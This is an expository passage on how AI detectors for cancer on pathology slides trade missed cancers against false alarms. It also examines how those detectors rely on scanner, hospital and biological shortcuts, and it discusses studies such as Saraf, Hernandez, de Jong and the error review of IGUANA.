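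$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.99-0.95} = 3.75\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When 10% of slides contain cancer, B is better if a miss is more than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. The positive predictive values rise to 68% for A and 35% for B. When half the slides contain cancer, the break-even ratio is below four, and nearly everyone would choose B. When only one slide in 1,000 contains cancer, the ratio is about 3,750.

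Real laboratories span much of this range. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, studied three English hospitals where between 55% and 76% of prostate biopsy cases were malignant before the study began. When cancer is this common, even a good detector has an unimpressive negative predictive value. If 75% of cases were malignant, setting A's negative predictive value would be 86%. The study's detector, a commercial product called Paige Prostate, had values of 76.7–83.3% during the phase in which pathologists looked at its output only after making their own diagnosis. These values are less alarming than they look, because nine of the 11 false negatives in that phase were atypical small acinar proliferation, a suspicious finding that falls short of a cancer diagnosis.

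A comparison on a single set of slides also shows how much the share of cancers matters. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a detector on 150 prostate slides, 109 of them malignant, and took a majority vote of 11 pathologists on the same slides. The detector missed no cancers and raised three false alarms. The pathologists missed two and raised two. On these slides the detector did better unless a miss costs less than half a false alarm, which nobody believes. If the same error rates held in a population with 1% cancer, the pathologists would do better unless a miss cost more than about 132 false alarms. (The differences are small enough to be due to chance.)

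### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm takes up a pathologist's attention, and sometimes it does little other harm. All three false alarms in the study by Saraf and colleagues came from folded tissue or a staining flaw. A pathologist can presumably dismiss such alarms quickly, although the detector had assigned two of them to the highest grade of cancer. Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues (2023) found in *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* that most false alarms came from benign tissue that resembles cancer or from dense inflammation. Pathologists considered most of these alarms useful because the tissue deserved a second look.

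When a second look is not enough, the pathologist can order extra antibody stains, which take time and money. Browning and colleagues found that, at all three hospitals, the odds that a case needed these stains were 50–67% lower when pathologists could consult the detector throughout than in the period before its introduction. The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have contributed. Still, it suggests that a detector with many false alarms, which can prompt extra tests, can also save tests by settling doubtful cases.

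If doubt remains, the patient may need another biopsy and will probably be anxious until the result arrives. In one case, the detector's output led a pathologist to change a diagnosis from benign to atypical small acinar proliferation. The patient then had regular blood tests, and his doctors would be quicker to repeat the biopsy if the results got worse. If the atypical tissue is harmless, he has gained nothing from the extra monitoring.

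The most harmful false alarm is one that a pathologist accepts, because the patient may then have surgery or radiotherapy for a cancer that does not exist. The FDA named both false positives and false negatives as risks when it authorised Paige Prostate. It judged that review by a qualified pathologist mitigates these risks, because the pathologist also knows the patient's history and can order further tests. A detector's 495 false alarms should therefore lead to far fewer than 495 wrong diagnoses. But if pathologists accepted even 1% of them, about five healthy patients would be diagnosed with cancer, as many as the cancers that setting A misses.

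*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows such a calculation to include medical, monetary, psychological and social harms. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how many hours of a pathologist's time, or how many weeks of anxiety, equal one delayed cancer treatment, and no experiment can settle that question.

### What a miss costs

Missing an aggressive cancer can delay treatment until it is too late for a cure. Saraf and colleagues add that a negative result may falsely reassure both patient and doctor, who might otherwise have investigated further. Because of this danger, their annotators labelled two kinds of suspicious but non-invasive tissue as low-grade cancer in the training data, knowing that this would probably cause more false alarms.

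Missing tumour in one sample does far less harm when other samples from the same patient also contain it. A prostate biopsy typically yields 12 to 18 cores of tissue, and a detector that overlooks tumour in one may find it in another. Tolkach and colleagues tested their detector on biopsies from five pathology departments. It found 97.1–100% of the slides with tumour, depending on the department and scanner, and flagged at least one slide from every patient with cancer. A woman whose only metastasis lies in one sentinel node lacks this protection, because her other nodes contain no tumour to find.

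Comparing only missed cancers with false alarms leaves out grading errors. The detector of Saraf and colleagues found all 109 cancers but graded 47 of them too high and five too low. It raised 16 of the 24 cancers in grade group 2 (out of five) to group 3. In the English hospitals, this distinction could decide whether doctors offered a man active surveillance (monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses). A patient could therefore lose that option because of a grading error on a slide that counts as a correct detection.

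### Cancers that would never have done harm

Adamson (2021) warned in *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed* that machine learning may find cancers that would never hurt the patient, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer, not a false alarm, so finding it counts as a success when a system is tested against pathologists' diagnoses. But as with a false alarm, treatment can only harm the patient.

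Suppose that one of the four additional cancers that setting B finds in the worked example would never have caused trouble. B then prevents only three harmful misses, so a miss has to be at least 495 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using B. The real figure is higher, because the fourth patient may have unnecessary treatment.

Cancers that would never cause harm are probably more common among those found only at a very sensitive setting. In the study by Saraf and colleagues, the two cancers that the detector found and the pathologists missed were small areas of low-grade tumour. Browning and colleagues describe a patient whose diagnosis changed from benign to cancer after his pathologist saw the detector's output. The cancer was in the lowest grade group, and he began active surveillance. This may save his life one day, or he may spend years having check-ups for a tumour that would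 never have bothered him.

The best evidence on this question concerns ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill the milk ducts of the breast but have not spread beyond them. *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* estimates that DCIS affected 56,500 women in the United States in 2024. Although only roughly 20–40% of untreated cases become invasive within ten years, most patients have surgery.

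The COMET trial tested whether women with low-risk DCIS could safely avoid surgery. The researchers randomly assigned 957 patients with hormone-sensitive DCIS of grade 1 or 2 to surgery or to active monitoring. *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025* reports that after two years, 4.2% of the monitored women and 5.9% of those assigned to surgery had invasive cancer in the same breast. Monitoring was no worse than surgery by the trial's standard, and most of the monitored women avoided an operation.

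Two years is a short time for DCIS. In an earlier trial cited by Thorat (2025) in *COMETgazing*, it took a median of 4.9 years to progress to invasive cancer in women who had no further treatment after surgery. Surgery also reveals invasive cancer that is already present, which may explain why the surgical group had more of it. Thorat suspects that some of these invasive cancers were overdiagnosed and would have grown very slowly or disappeared. The LORETTA trial, which gave women with low-risk DCIS the drug tamoxifen without surgery, was less encouraging. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that an estimated 9.8% had invasive cancer at five years, above the trial's limit of 7%, although the uncertainty ranged from 5.2% to 16.1%.

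COMET suggests that finding DCIS may be worth less than a calculation focused on treatment would assume, at least if the usual response is an operation. It does not show that a detector can safely miss low-risk DCIS, because the women in the monitoring group knew their diagnosis and had regular examinations, unlike a woman whose DCIS goes unnoticed. The trial's results also make false alarms near the boundary between atypical ductal hyperplasia and low-grade DCIS more serious. Pathologists distinguish the two mainly by the size of the abnormal area, with a dividing line of about 2 mm or two duct spaces. Hernandez and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis of atypia only about half the time, so it is sometimes unclear whether a flag near this boundary is a false alarm.

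### How use changes the balance

Saraf and colleagues argue that false alarms are the lesser problem in an assistive workflow because a pathologist can correct them, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. Their argument is most convincing when the laboratory reports unflagged slides automatically. Under setting A, 9,410 slides would go unread, and five of them would contain cancer. A false alarm would only lead a pathologist to read a slide they would have read without the detector.

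According to Saraf and colleagues, a pathologist needs between 20 minutes and more than an hour to read a case of 12 to 18 cores, or very roughly one to five minutes per core. At that rate, the 1,485 extra false alarms from setting B would take about 28 to 124 hours to read, or 7 to 31 hours for each additional cancer found. Many laboratories would consider that a good use of time, particularly since B would still leave 7,921 slides unread.

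The developer Paige's *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* promotes this kind of reduction in workload. It reports that in a test on 1,876 biopsy slides, pathologists would have had to review only 589. The negative predictive value was an excellent 99.2%, but that still implies that about ten of the other 1,287 slides were misses.

A laboratory can have less reason to accept extra false alarms, and so to choose setting B, when the detector is a second reader than when it reports automatically. Suppose a pathologist has already read every slide in the worked example and missed five of the 100 cancers. If the detector's misses are unrelated to hers, setting A catches 4.75 of those five on average and setting B catches 4.95. B gains only a fifth of a cancer for its 1,485 extra false alarms, so it is justified only if a missed cancer is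 at least as bad as about 7,425 false alarms. But the same cancers are probably difficult for both the pathologist and the detector. If her five misses included all four cancers that B finds and A misses, the figure would be 371 again.

Frequent false alarms may also cause misses. Under setting B, the pathologist sees 20 false alarms for each cancer, compared with about five under setting A. If this makes her hasty and she dismisses four more real cancers than she would have under A, B loses its advantage. Saraf and colleagues similarly worry that too many false alarms would reduce confidence in the system.

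A missed cancer is usually worse than a single false alarm that a pathologist can correct, but it is not always worse than an unnecessary operation. Preventing one missed cancer may not be worth several thousand extra flags.

### What the prostate detectors achieve

Developers of prostate cancer detectors have published results at several trade-offs between missed cancers and false alarms. The last two columns of this table apply those results to 10,000 slides with 100 cancers.

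| Detector and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate, 610 slides | 97.4% | 94.8% | 2.6 | 515 |
| Paige Prostate, 728 slides | 94.5% | 94.0% | 5.5 | 594 |
| Paige Prostate, 1,876 slides | 97.7% | 99.3% | 2.3 | 69 |
| Galen Prostate algorithm, 2,501 slides | 99.6% | 90.1% | 0.4 | 980 |
| Galen Prostate algorithm, 1,627 slides | 98.5% | 97.3% | 1.5 | 264 |
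| Saraf and colleagues, 150 slides | 100% | 92.7% | 0 | 723 |

The result on 610 slides comes from Saraf and colleagues. *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis* (2023) reports that these slides came from 218 institutions. The result on 728 slides comes from *Paige Prostate*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's record.

Saraf and colleagues also list the Galen Prostate algorithm, but with a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 99.6%, as an example of a system that avoids false alarms but misses more cancers. They appear to have swapped the two figures, since *New AI Algorithm Can Accurately Identify, Grade Prostate Cancer* (Prostate Cancer News Today, 2020) gives the sensitivity as 99.6% and the specificity as 90.1%. A laboratory using Saraf and colleagues' figures would expect the algorithm to miss about ten of the 100 cancers and raise 40 false alarms.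 Using the 2020 article's figures, it would expect fewer than one missed cancer and 980 false alarms.

A laboratory cannot use the table to choose which detector to buy, because each result comes from different slides. Sensitivity is lower in a collection with many tiny tumours, and specificity is lower in one with much inflamed or badly prepared tissue. The three results for Paige Prostate differ more than eightfold in false alarms, far more than many competing products differ from each other. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that the most favourable of the three tests also showed problems with how the software handled poor-quality scans.

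The 100% sensitivity in the last row is also uncertain, although Saraf and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%. The detector missed none of 109 cancers, so by the formula for tests without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.7%, or slightly more because some slides came from the same patient. At that rate, it would miss nearly three of the 100 cancers, about as many as Paige Prostate did on the 610 slides.

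### Using the formula with an opaque model

The threshold formula works only if $p$ is the real probability of cancer, and a detector's score may look like a probability without being one. Tolkach and colleagues flagged a slide when the highest tumour probability in any of its regions reached 0.85. If this were the probability that the slide contained cancer, the formula would imply that a false alarm is nearly six times as bad as a miss, which they surely did not believe. The score is the highest of many, and they chose the cut-off using a small set of slides kept back from training. To use the formula directly, they would need calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the slides given a 5% chance of cancer contain it.

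A laboratory can avoid this requirement by comparing whole settings, as in the worked example. It then needs only each setting's sensitivity and specificity, but these have to hold for its own patients. Tolkach and colleagues kept their threshold fixed, and specificity still ranged from 87.5% to 97.6% across their groups of slides. On 10,000 slides with 100 cancers, that range corresponds to between about 240 and 1,240 false alarms. Tolkach and colleagues regard the variation as clinically acceptable, and they may be right for a detector whose output a pathologist always checks.

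Larger changes can make the calculation worthless. Suppose a laboratory counts a missed cancer as equal to 100 false alarms and chooses setting A, expecting total harm equivalent to 995 false alarms. If specificity at that setting falls to 5%, as it did for the breast detectors of Hernandez and colleagues at the Spanish hospital, the total rises to 9,905 even if sensitivity stays at 95%. That is slightly worse than flagging every slide without a detector, which would total 9,900.

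The laboratory would at least notice, because the detector would flag nearly every slide. A fall in sensitivity is harder to see. If it dropped from 95% to 80%, the detector would miss 20 cancers instead of five, but it would still flag 575 slides, down from 590. A laboratory that reports unflagged slides automatically would have little reason to suspect anything. Its staff also could not predict whether their stain or scanner would cause such a drop, because they do not know what the detector responds to.

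## Controlled experiments on what the model relies on

A laboratory can test whether a detector depends on the scanner by scanning the same slides on a second machine and comparing the detector's scores. If the scores change, the detector depends on the scanner, because the tissue is identical. Researchers have run many experiments in this way, changing one thing, keeping everything else as constant as they can, and observing the output.

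Controlled experiments don't require anyone to understand the model's parameters. But they test only what someone chooses to change, so a detector whose results hold up across scanners may still depend on the stain, or on something nobody has thought of. The experiments also provide little evidence about harm, because a real dependence may be too weak to change any patient's result. Only data from ordinary use can show how often results change.

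Some of the first clear cases came from chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported the pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, and in 2021 DeGrave and colleagues reported similar shortcuts in models for detecting COVID-19. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer* (Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes chest X-ray networks that relied on hospital tags and the patient's position instead of the lungs.

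Their own experiment used 13 public collections of cancer images, including skin photographs, CT scans and stained tissue. They cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from each corner and the centre of every image and trained four common types of network on the squares alone. They reasoned that squares this small should contain no useful medical information, so the networks should do no better than chance, but accuracy reached 93% in some cases.

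This test is fair for skin photographs whose corners show only background, but it is weaker for microscope images, because their corners usually show tissue too, and the tissue's colour alone may be informative. In one of the breast collections, about 69% of the images show cancer, so accuracy should be compared with the 69% that a network would score by always answering "cancer". The 7,909 images in that collection came from only 82 patients, so a network could also have scored well by recognising patients, unless each patient's images were all in either the training data or the test data. The experiment gives good reason to distrust high scores on these collections, but it does not identify which cue the networks used.

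### The hospital signature

Laboratories differ in their stains and scanners, and a foundation model's output may reflect those differences as well as the tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) measured this by passing 2,000 image tiles through ten foundation models. The tiles covered five cancer types and came from five medical centres, although not every centre supplied every type. If a model's output did not depend on the centre, tiles with similar outputs would tend to show the same kind of tissue, wherever they came from.

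For each tile, the team found the 50 other tiles with the most similar numbers. They counted how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, and divided one total by the other:

$$R = \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n}{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tiles. Of the 50 neighbours of tile $i$, $t_i$ have its cancer type and $m_i$ come from its medical centre. If the average tile had 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, this robustness index would be 0.75.

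Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than the older Phikon's 0.84. A model that returned random numbers would score about 1, because with this mix of tiles a random neighbour has a 21% chance of sharing the cancer type and the same chance of sharing the centre.

A simple classifier could also identify the centre directly from Phikon-v2's numerical output. It was right for 99% of tiles, but identified the correct cancer type for only 83%. With UNI2-h, the figures were 96% and 75%.

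A model could record which hospital a tile came from without making mistakes because of it, so de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each tile the most common cancer type among its closest neighbours. For misclassified breast and colon tiles, they checked where the neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from. The tiles came from five centres, so if the centre made no difference, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would have come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre, so a breast tile was mistaken for colon largely because it resembled colon tissue from that centre.

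Few shortcut experiments connect a cue to particular errors this directly. The task was artificial, however, because pathologists don't need software to tell breast tissue from colon tissue. Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, a detector trained to find cancer can learn to give less weight to the numbers that reflect the hospital. The centres also differed in both their patients and their equipment, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of stain, scanner and patients.

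A later benchmark called PathoROB, by Kömen and colleagues, covers 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) summarises its result as persistent sensitivity to non-biological variation, and gives its revised index:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

$SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and $OS$ is the number with another class from the same centre. The index leaves out neighbours that match in both class and centre, such as another tile from the same tumour. These neighbours do not show whether the tissue or the hospital matters more, but they add to both totals in the earlier ratio and pull it towards 1. The revised index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two influences are equal.

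The fine-tuning paper measured seven models in this way, and six scored above 0.5, though all seven scored well below 1. The six included UNI2-h and Virchow, which had both scored below 1 on the earlier ratio. So the claim that the hospital outweighs the tissue in nearly every model depends on which tiles and how many neighbours the researchers use.

### The same slide on different scanners

Scanning the same slide on different scanners keeps the patient and the stain constant. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at the company Lunit scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six commercial scanners for *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025). They used five foundation models to predict whether a tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug, and tested the predictions on 224 of the specimens.

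For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its six scores by their average. This ratio would be zero for a detector that ignored the scanner. Its average over all specimens ranged from 0.32 for H-optimus-0 to 0.45 for Prov-GigaPath, so a specimen's scores typically varied by about a third or more of their average, even though the tissue had not changed.

These figures can exaggerate small changes in the scores. The scores are log-odds, which are near zero when the predicted probability is near 50%, and dividing a small change by a number near zero can give a large result. The figures also don't show how many patients would have received a different result on a different scanner, which a hospital would want to know.

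UNI's predictions varied by 0.40, about as much as the other models'. But when the team plotted the specimens in two dimensions, most models' points clustered by scanner and UNI's did not. A laboratory that relied on this easier check would have wrongly concluded that UNI was unaffected.

A stable AUC can be just as misleading. The fine-tuning paper cites an experiment by Thiringer and colleagues (2026), who also compared scans of the same slides from different devices. AUC remained largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner. Neither a larger model nor more pre-training reliably helped. If a laboratory uses a fixed operating threshold, such a shift can change how many slides it flags even when their ranking stays the same.

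### Training the scanner out

Developers can also use repeated scans for training, because a model should treat scans of the same specimen alike. Carloni and colleagues added a small network between the foundation model and the rest of the detector. Their method, ScanGen, trains this network to produce similar numbers for scans of one specimen from different scanners, and different numbers for scans of different specimens from one scanner. The variation between scanners fell for all five foundation models, by 8% for Prov-GigaPath and 69% for Phikon. The AUC for EGFR rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in each case.

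The training scans came from the same six types of scanner as the test scans, so these figures do not show how well ScanGen would work on a new type. When the team trained it on only three types, the variation across all six still fell by 27%, which suggests that some of the benefit carries over to scanners not used in training. ScanGen also has to be retrained for each new task.

SPECTRA, the method in the fine-tuning paper, adjusts the foundation model itself, so any detector built on it could benefit. Its developers used a public collection of 46 tissue types prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven scanners. They trained the model to take a tile and find the one showing the same spot under another stain or scanner, from among hundreds of tiles showing other spots. The number of parameters they trained was less than 5% of the number in the original model.

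| Foundation model | Ratio of de Jong and colleagues (even at 1) | PathoROB index before SPECTRA (even at 0.5) | PathoROB index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

Across the seven models, the gain ranged from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. These gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because the developers chose which version of each model to keep by its PathoROB index. The average AUC on 38 separate classification tasks does not have this problem, and it also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

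On one large tissue collection, however, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five percentage points on average. The models may have lost a shortcut that had been raising their scores on that collection, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue. The developers say their experiments cannot distinguish these two explanations. Calibration also got worse for four of the seven models, which matters to anyone who wants to use the threshold formula. None of the tests measured how accurately a finished detector diagnoses patients.

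### Biological cues that point to the wrong thing

A scanner's colours have nothing to do with disease, so a developer who finds that a model relies on them knows something is wrong. A cue is harder to judge when it reflects a real biological feature other than the one the model is supposed to detect.

This problem arises with biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour, often molecular, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories usually measure them with separate tests, but developers hope to predict them from the ordinary stained slide. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such predictions in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

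One example is the BRAF gene in colorectal cancer. BRAF mutations are common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI) and rarer in tumours without it. MSI is a fault in DNA repair that lets errors build up in short repeated stretches of DNA. An earlier study, *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, obtained an AUC of 0.94 for MSI and 0.82 for BRAF from slides. A model that recognised only MSI could also predict BRAF fairly well, so the second figure does not by itself show that a BRAF mutation leaves a visible mark on the tissue.

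In a hypothetical set of 1,000 colorectal tumours, 150 have MSI, and 75 of these also have a BRAF mutation. Of the other 850, 50 have the mutation. A model that called every MSI tumour BRAF-mutated and every other tumour unmutated would find 75 of the 125 mutations, a sensitivity of 60%, with a specificity of 91%. Its AUC would be about 0.76, although it had learned nothing about BRAF. Among only the tumours with MSI, or only those without it, the model would give every tumour the same answer, so its AUC would be 0.5.

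Dawood and colleagues first looked for pairs of biomarkers, or a biomarker and a feature such as tumour grade, that occur together more or less often than expected by chance. They then split the patients by one member of the pair and measured how well the model predicted the other within each group. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they used permutation tests, which shuffle labels many times and record the resulting differences.

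In their replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), the researchers report that the AUC for BRAF dropped substantially when they split the patients by MSI, and that the AUC for MSI dropped when they split the patients by BRAF. Confusing the two could lead to the wrong drug, because MSI predicts a good response to a form of immunotherapy, while doctors treat tumours that have the most common BRAF mutation by combining drugs that block the BRAF protein with other drugs.

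A model that relies on a companion feature can fail in patients in whom that feature and the target no longer occur together. A model for predicting TP53 mutations in endometrial cancers had an AUC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in one collection. Among high-grade tumours in a second collection, the AUC was 0.36, so the model tended to rank tumours without a mutation above those with one. The paper attributes this to a weaker association between TP53 mutations and high grade in the second collection. That can't be the whole explanation, because grade varies little within a group of high-grade tumours. Other companion features probably contributed, and chance may have too if the group was small.

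A reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models the team had chosen. The team added TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides with their pathology reports, and a version that predicts all the biomarkers at once. Both still performed worse within groups. The team also trained a separate model on each grade of breast cancer, and the AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. This result is weaker evidence than the others because each model was trained on fewer patients.

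The most practical comparison is with tumour grade, the pathologist's rating of how abnormal a cancer looks. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports scores of just over 80% for the AI systems on some prediction tasks, compared with around 75% for grade alone. The announcement calls these figures accuracy, but the authors told reviewers that they measured performance by AUC, so the figures are probably AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. The models do seem to improve on grade, but pathologists already record the grade, so a hospital would gain only the difference of about five points.

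Cancer detection is less prone to this problem than mutation prediction, because tumour cells are visible on the slide and a mutation may not be. But developers of cancer detectors could use the same test. If heavy inflammation is more common on cancer slides, for example, developers could measure sensitivity and specificity separately for slides with and without it.

### What an atypia detector responds to

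Hernandez and colleagues investigated several possible causes of failure in one kind of detector, and wrote down their main hypotheses before seeing the results. Using each of four foundation models in turn, they trained it on 547 breast slides from 189 patients to sort slides into seven types, from normal tissue to invasive cancer. It separated cancer from everything else well, with an AUC of 0.94–0.95, but recognised atypia poorly.

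The labels were part of the problem. Each slide was labeled only with the most severe lesion that experts had outlined on it, so a slide with a large area of atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH) and a tiny focus of DCIS counted as DCIS. Only 39% of the slides with outlined ADH carried the ADH label, so most of the ADH tissue used in training was labeled as something more severe.

The labels also distort the test results, because a detector that responds to the ADH on a DCIS slide may be scored as wrong even though the ADH is there. The AUC for telling ADH slides from DCIS slides was 0.61–0.65 when the DCIS slides also contained outlined atypia, and 0.76–0.79 when they did not. The team did not plan this comparison, and it involved only 51 DCIS slides, so the difference could be due to chance. At the Spanish hospital, where a pathologist had chosen slides with a single type of lesion, the AUC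 was 0.92–0.96, but those slides may have been unusually clear examples.

To see how the detector reacted to a lesion, the researchers took the numbers the foundation model had produced for the tiles in an outlined region and added them to those for a benign slide from another patient. This avoided pasting tissue into an image, where the detector might have reacted to the join. The edited slide is still artificial, since no patient's tissue produced that combination.

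Adding eight ADH regions raised the predicted probability of cancer by 20 percentage points and that of atypia by only six. A single ADH region from a slide with invasive cancer raised the probability of cancer by 3–7 points, while one from a slide labelled ADH raised it by less than one point.

Retraining gave no sign that the slide labels were to blame. Hernandez and colleagues leave two other explanations open. ADH that grows beside a cancer may be more like DCIS than other ADH is, in which case the detector is responding to something the expert's label leaves out. Or the experts may have outlined some DCIS as ADH. The experiment shows that the detector treats this tissue as a sign of cancer, but not whether it is wrong to do so.

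The researchers also tried the reverse, deleting the lesion that had given a slide its label and comparing the effect with that of deleting the same number of random tiles. On DCIS slides, the detector's score for cancer fell, as it should. On slides with ADH or flat epithelial atypia (another early abnormality), deleting the lesion did not lower the score for atypia. The detector must have based that score largely on other tissue. Some of that tissue may have been atypia that the experts had not outlined, since they marked only representative regions.

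Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the detector was failing because it couldn't find the small lesions, which typically covered 0.17% of an atypical slide. When they showed it only the outlined lesion, it became better at telling atypia from benign tissue, but not at the three finer distinctions, such as ADH from DCIS. They then trained a separate classifier for each distinction on outlined lesions, each with its own label. These classifiers raised the AUC on all four distinctions by a further 0.06 to 0.29. So the foundation models' numbers contain information that separates the lesions, but the slide detector fails to use it. The separate classifiers could not replace the detector in a clinic, because an expert would have to outline every lesion first.

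A hospital that ran several detectors built on different foundation models could still miss many of the errors, because the detectors often got the same slides wrong. All four misclassified the same 40% of the atypical slides, compared with 12% of the malignant ones and 6% of the benign ones. If their errors had been independent, each detector would have had to misclassify about 80% of the atypical slides to produce that overlap, and none misclassified that many. The detectors shared their training slides and labels, which may explain some of the agreement. Some of the slides are probably also difficult to classify, since pathologists disagree about atypia too.

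### Why the detector flagged benign slides at new hospitals

At the Spanish hospital, specificity fell to 0.00–0.07, although the average AUC barely changed. Specificity also fell in HISTAI, the second outside collection.

AUC can hide a fall like this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose benign slides score between 0.1 and 0.3, cancers score above 0.8, and the threshold is 0.35. If a new scanner adds 0.3 to every benign score, the cancers still rank higher, so the AUC for separating them from benign slides is still perfect, but the detector now flags every benign slide. Something like this happened at the hospital, where benign slides scored closer to abnormal than those in the original collection had, but the detector could still rank cancers above the rest. In HISTAI, the ranking also got worse, and the AUC for cancer against everything else fell from 0.95 to 0.85.

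At the hospital, the detector was worse at identifying atypia than cancer. It tended to give harmless overgrowth of duct cells a higher probability of atypia or cancer than it gave atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), so its AUC for telling them apart was 0.21–0.41, which is worse than chance. This comparison used only 19 slides, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the hospital's different mix of lesions explained the fall in AUC. Reweighting the original collection to match that mix gave an expected AUC of 0.77–0.83 for distinguishing benign tissue from atypia. The observed AUC was 0.45–0.60, so the mix could not explain the fall.

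They next trained a classifier to tell which of the two places a tile came from. It did so perfectly (AUC 1.00), even on tiles of fat, which contain nothing of diagnostic interest. The difference it relied on also matched the shift in the benign slides. This suggests that the difference came from how the slides were prepared or scanned. The original collection was scanned on Leica scanners and the hospital's slides on Philips scanners, but the stains and patients also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scanner.

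If the team had found the whole cause, removing it should have restored the detector. They tried several ways of doing this:

- Matching the average and spread of each of the hospital's tile numbers to the original collection, or erasing the difference between the two places and retraining, raised specificity by only 0.02 to 0.05 with three of the foundation models. The gain was larger with UNI2, but sensitivity fell below 90%.
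- Adjusting the colours of the images improved specificity clearly enough to meet the team's standard with only two of the four models. In HISTAI, it made matters worse, and specificity fell from 0.22 to 0.15.
- Choosing a new threshold from 100 of the hospital's own slides did not restore the original balance of sensitivity and specificity either.

The last failure is the most discouraging for a hospital, because the threshold is the easiest thing to change. No threshold can separate benign from atypical slides when their scores overlap almost completely, as they did here. Hernandez and colleagues could tell from a single tile of fat which of the two places a slide came from, but they could not say which difference between the places made the detector score benign tissue as abnormal.

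## Reviews of the cases a model got wrong

A controlled experiment can test only a cause that someone has thought of. Researchers can also start from a model's errors and look for their causes. They run the model on archived slides with known diagnoses, and pathologists re-read the slides on which the model's output and the diagnosis disagree. The pathologists record what the model missed and what could have made it hard to see. In the most thorough reviews, clinicians then go through each patient's records and judge what would have happened if the hospital had acted on the model's output.

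Clinicians rarely review a model's errors in this way. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, searched the literature and found no paper that specifically discussed how to assess the errors of AI tools in this field. They note that developers usually train networks as if all errors were equally bad, although missing a bowel cancer may be fatal and missing mild inflammation may have no consequences. The cost formula makes the same simplification by giving every miss the same $C_{FN}$.

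### What IGUANA missed

IGUANA (Interpretable Gland-Graphs using a Neural Aggregator) sorts biopsies from the colon and rectum into normal and abnormal. Its developers, Graham, Minhas and colleagues, describe it in *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (2023) and want it to report normal slides without a pathologist. It is less opaque than most detectors because it represents a slide as a network of glands and measures 25 named features, such as the architecture of the glands and the form of their nuclei.

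In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) reviewed IGUANA's misses on 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients at one hospital trust in Coventry, England. IGUANA's AUC on these slides was 0.98. About 2,120 of the slides (42%) were abnormal, and IGUANA called 220 of them normal, giving a sensitivity of about 90%. It flagged 116 of the roughly 2,930 normal slides, giving a specificity of about 96%.

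A laboratory that used IGUANA at this setting for automatic reporting would leave about 3,000 slides unread, and one in 14 of those would be abnormal, despite the model's AUC of 0.98. The setting is odd for a screening tool because it produces almost twice as many misses as false alarms. According to Evans and colleagues, specificity stays high at more sensitive settings, so a hospital could probably avoid some of these misses by lowering the threshold.

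A consultant pathologist and a trainee each re-read 218 of the missed slides; the other two could not be retrieved. Only six were of poor quality. About half showed acute or chronic inflammation, and 31 showed hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless growths. Another 21 showed microscopic colitis, an inflammation that is invisible to the naked eye, and 13 showed low-grade adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Ten were normal or had only insignificant abnormalities. One slide contained a definite cancer, and two more had a fragment with malignant cells that may have been contamination.

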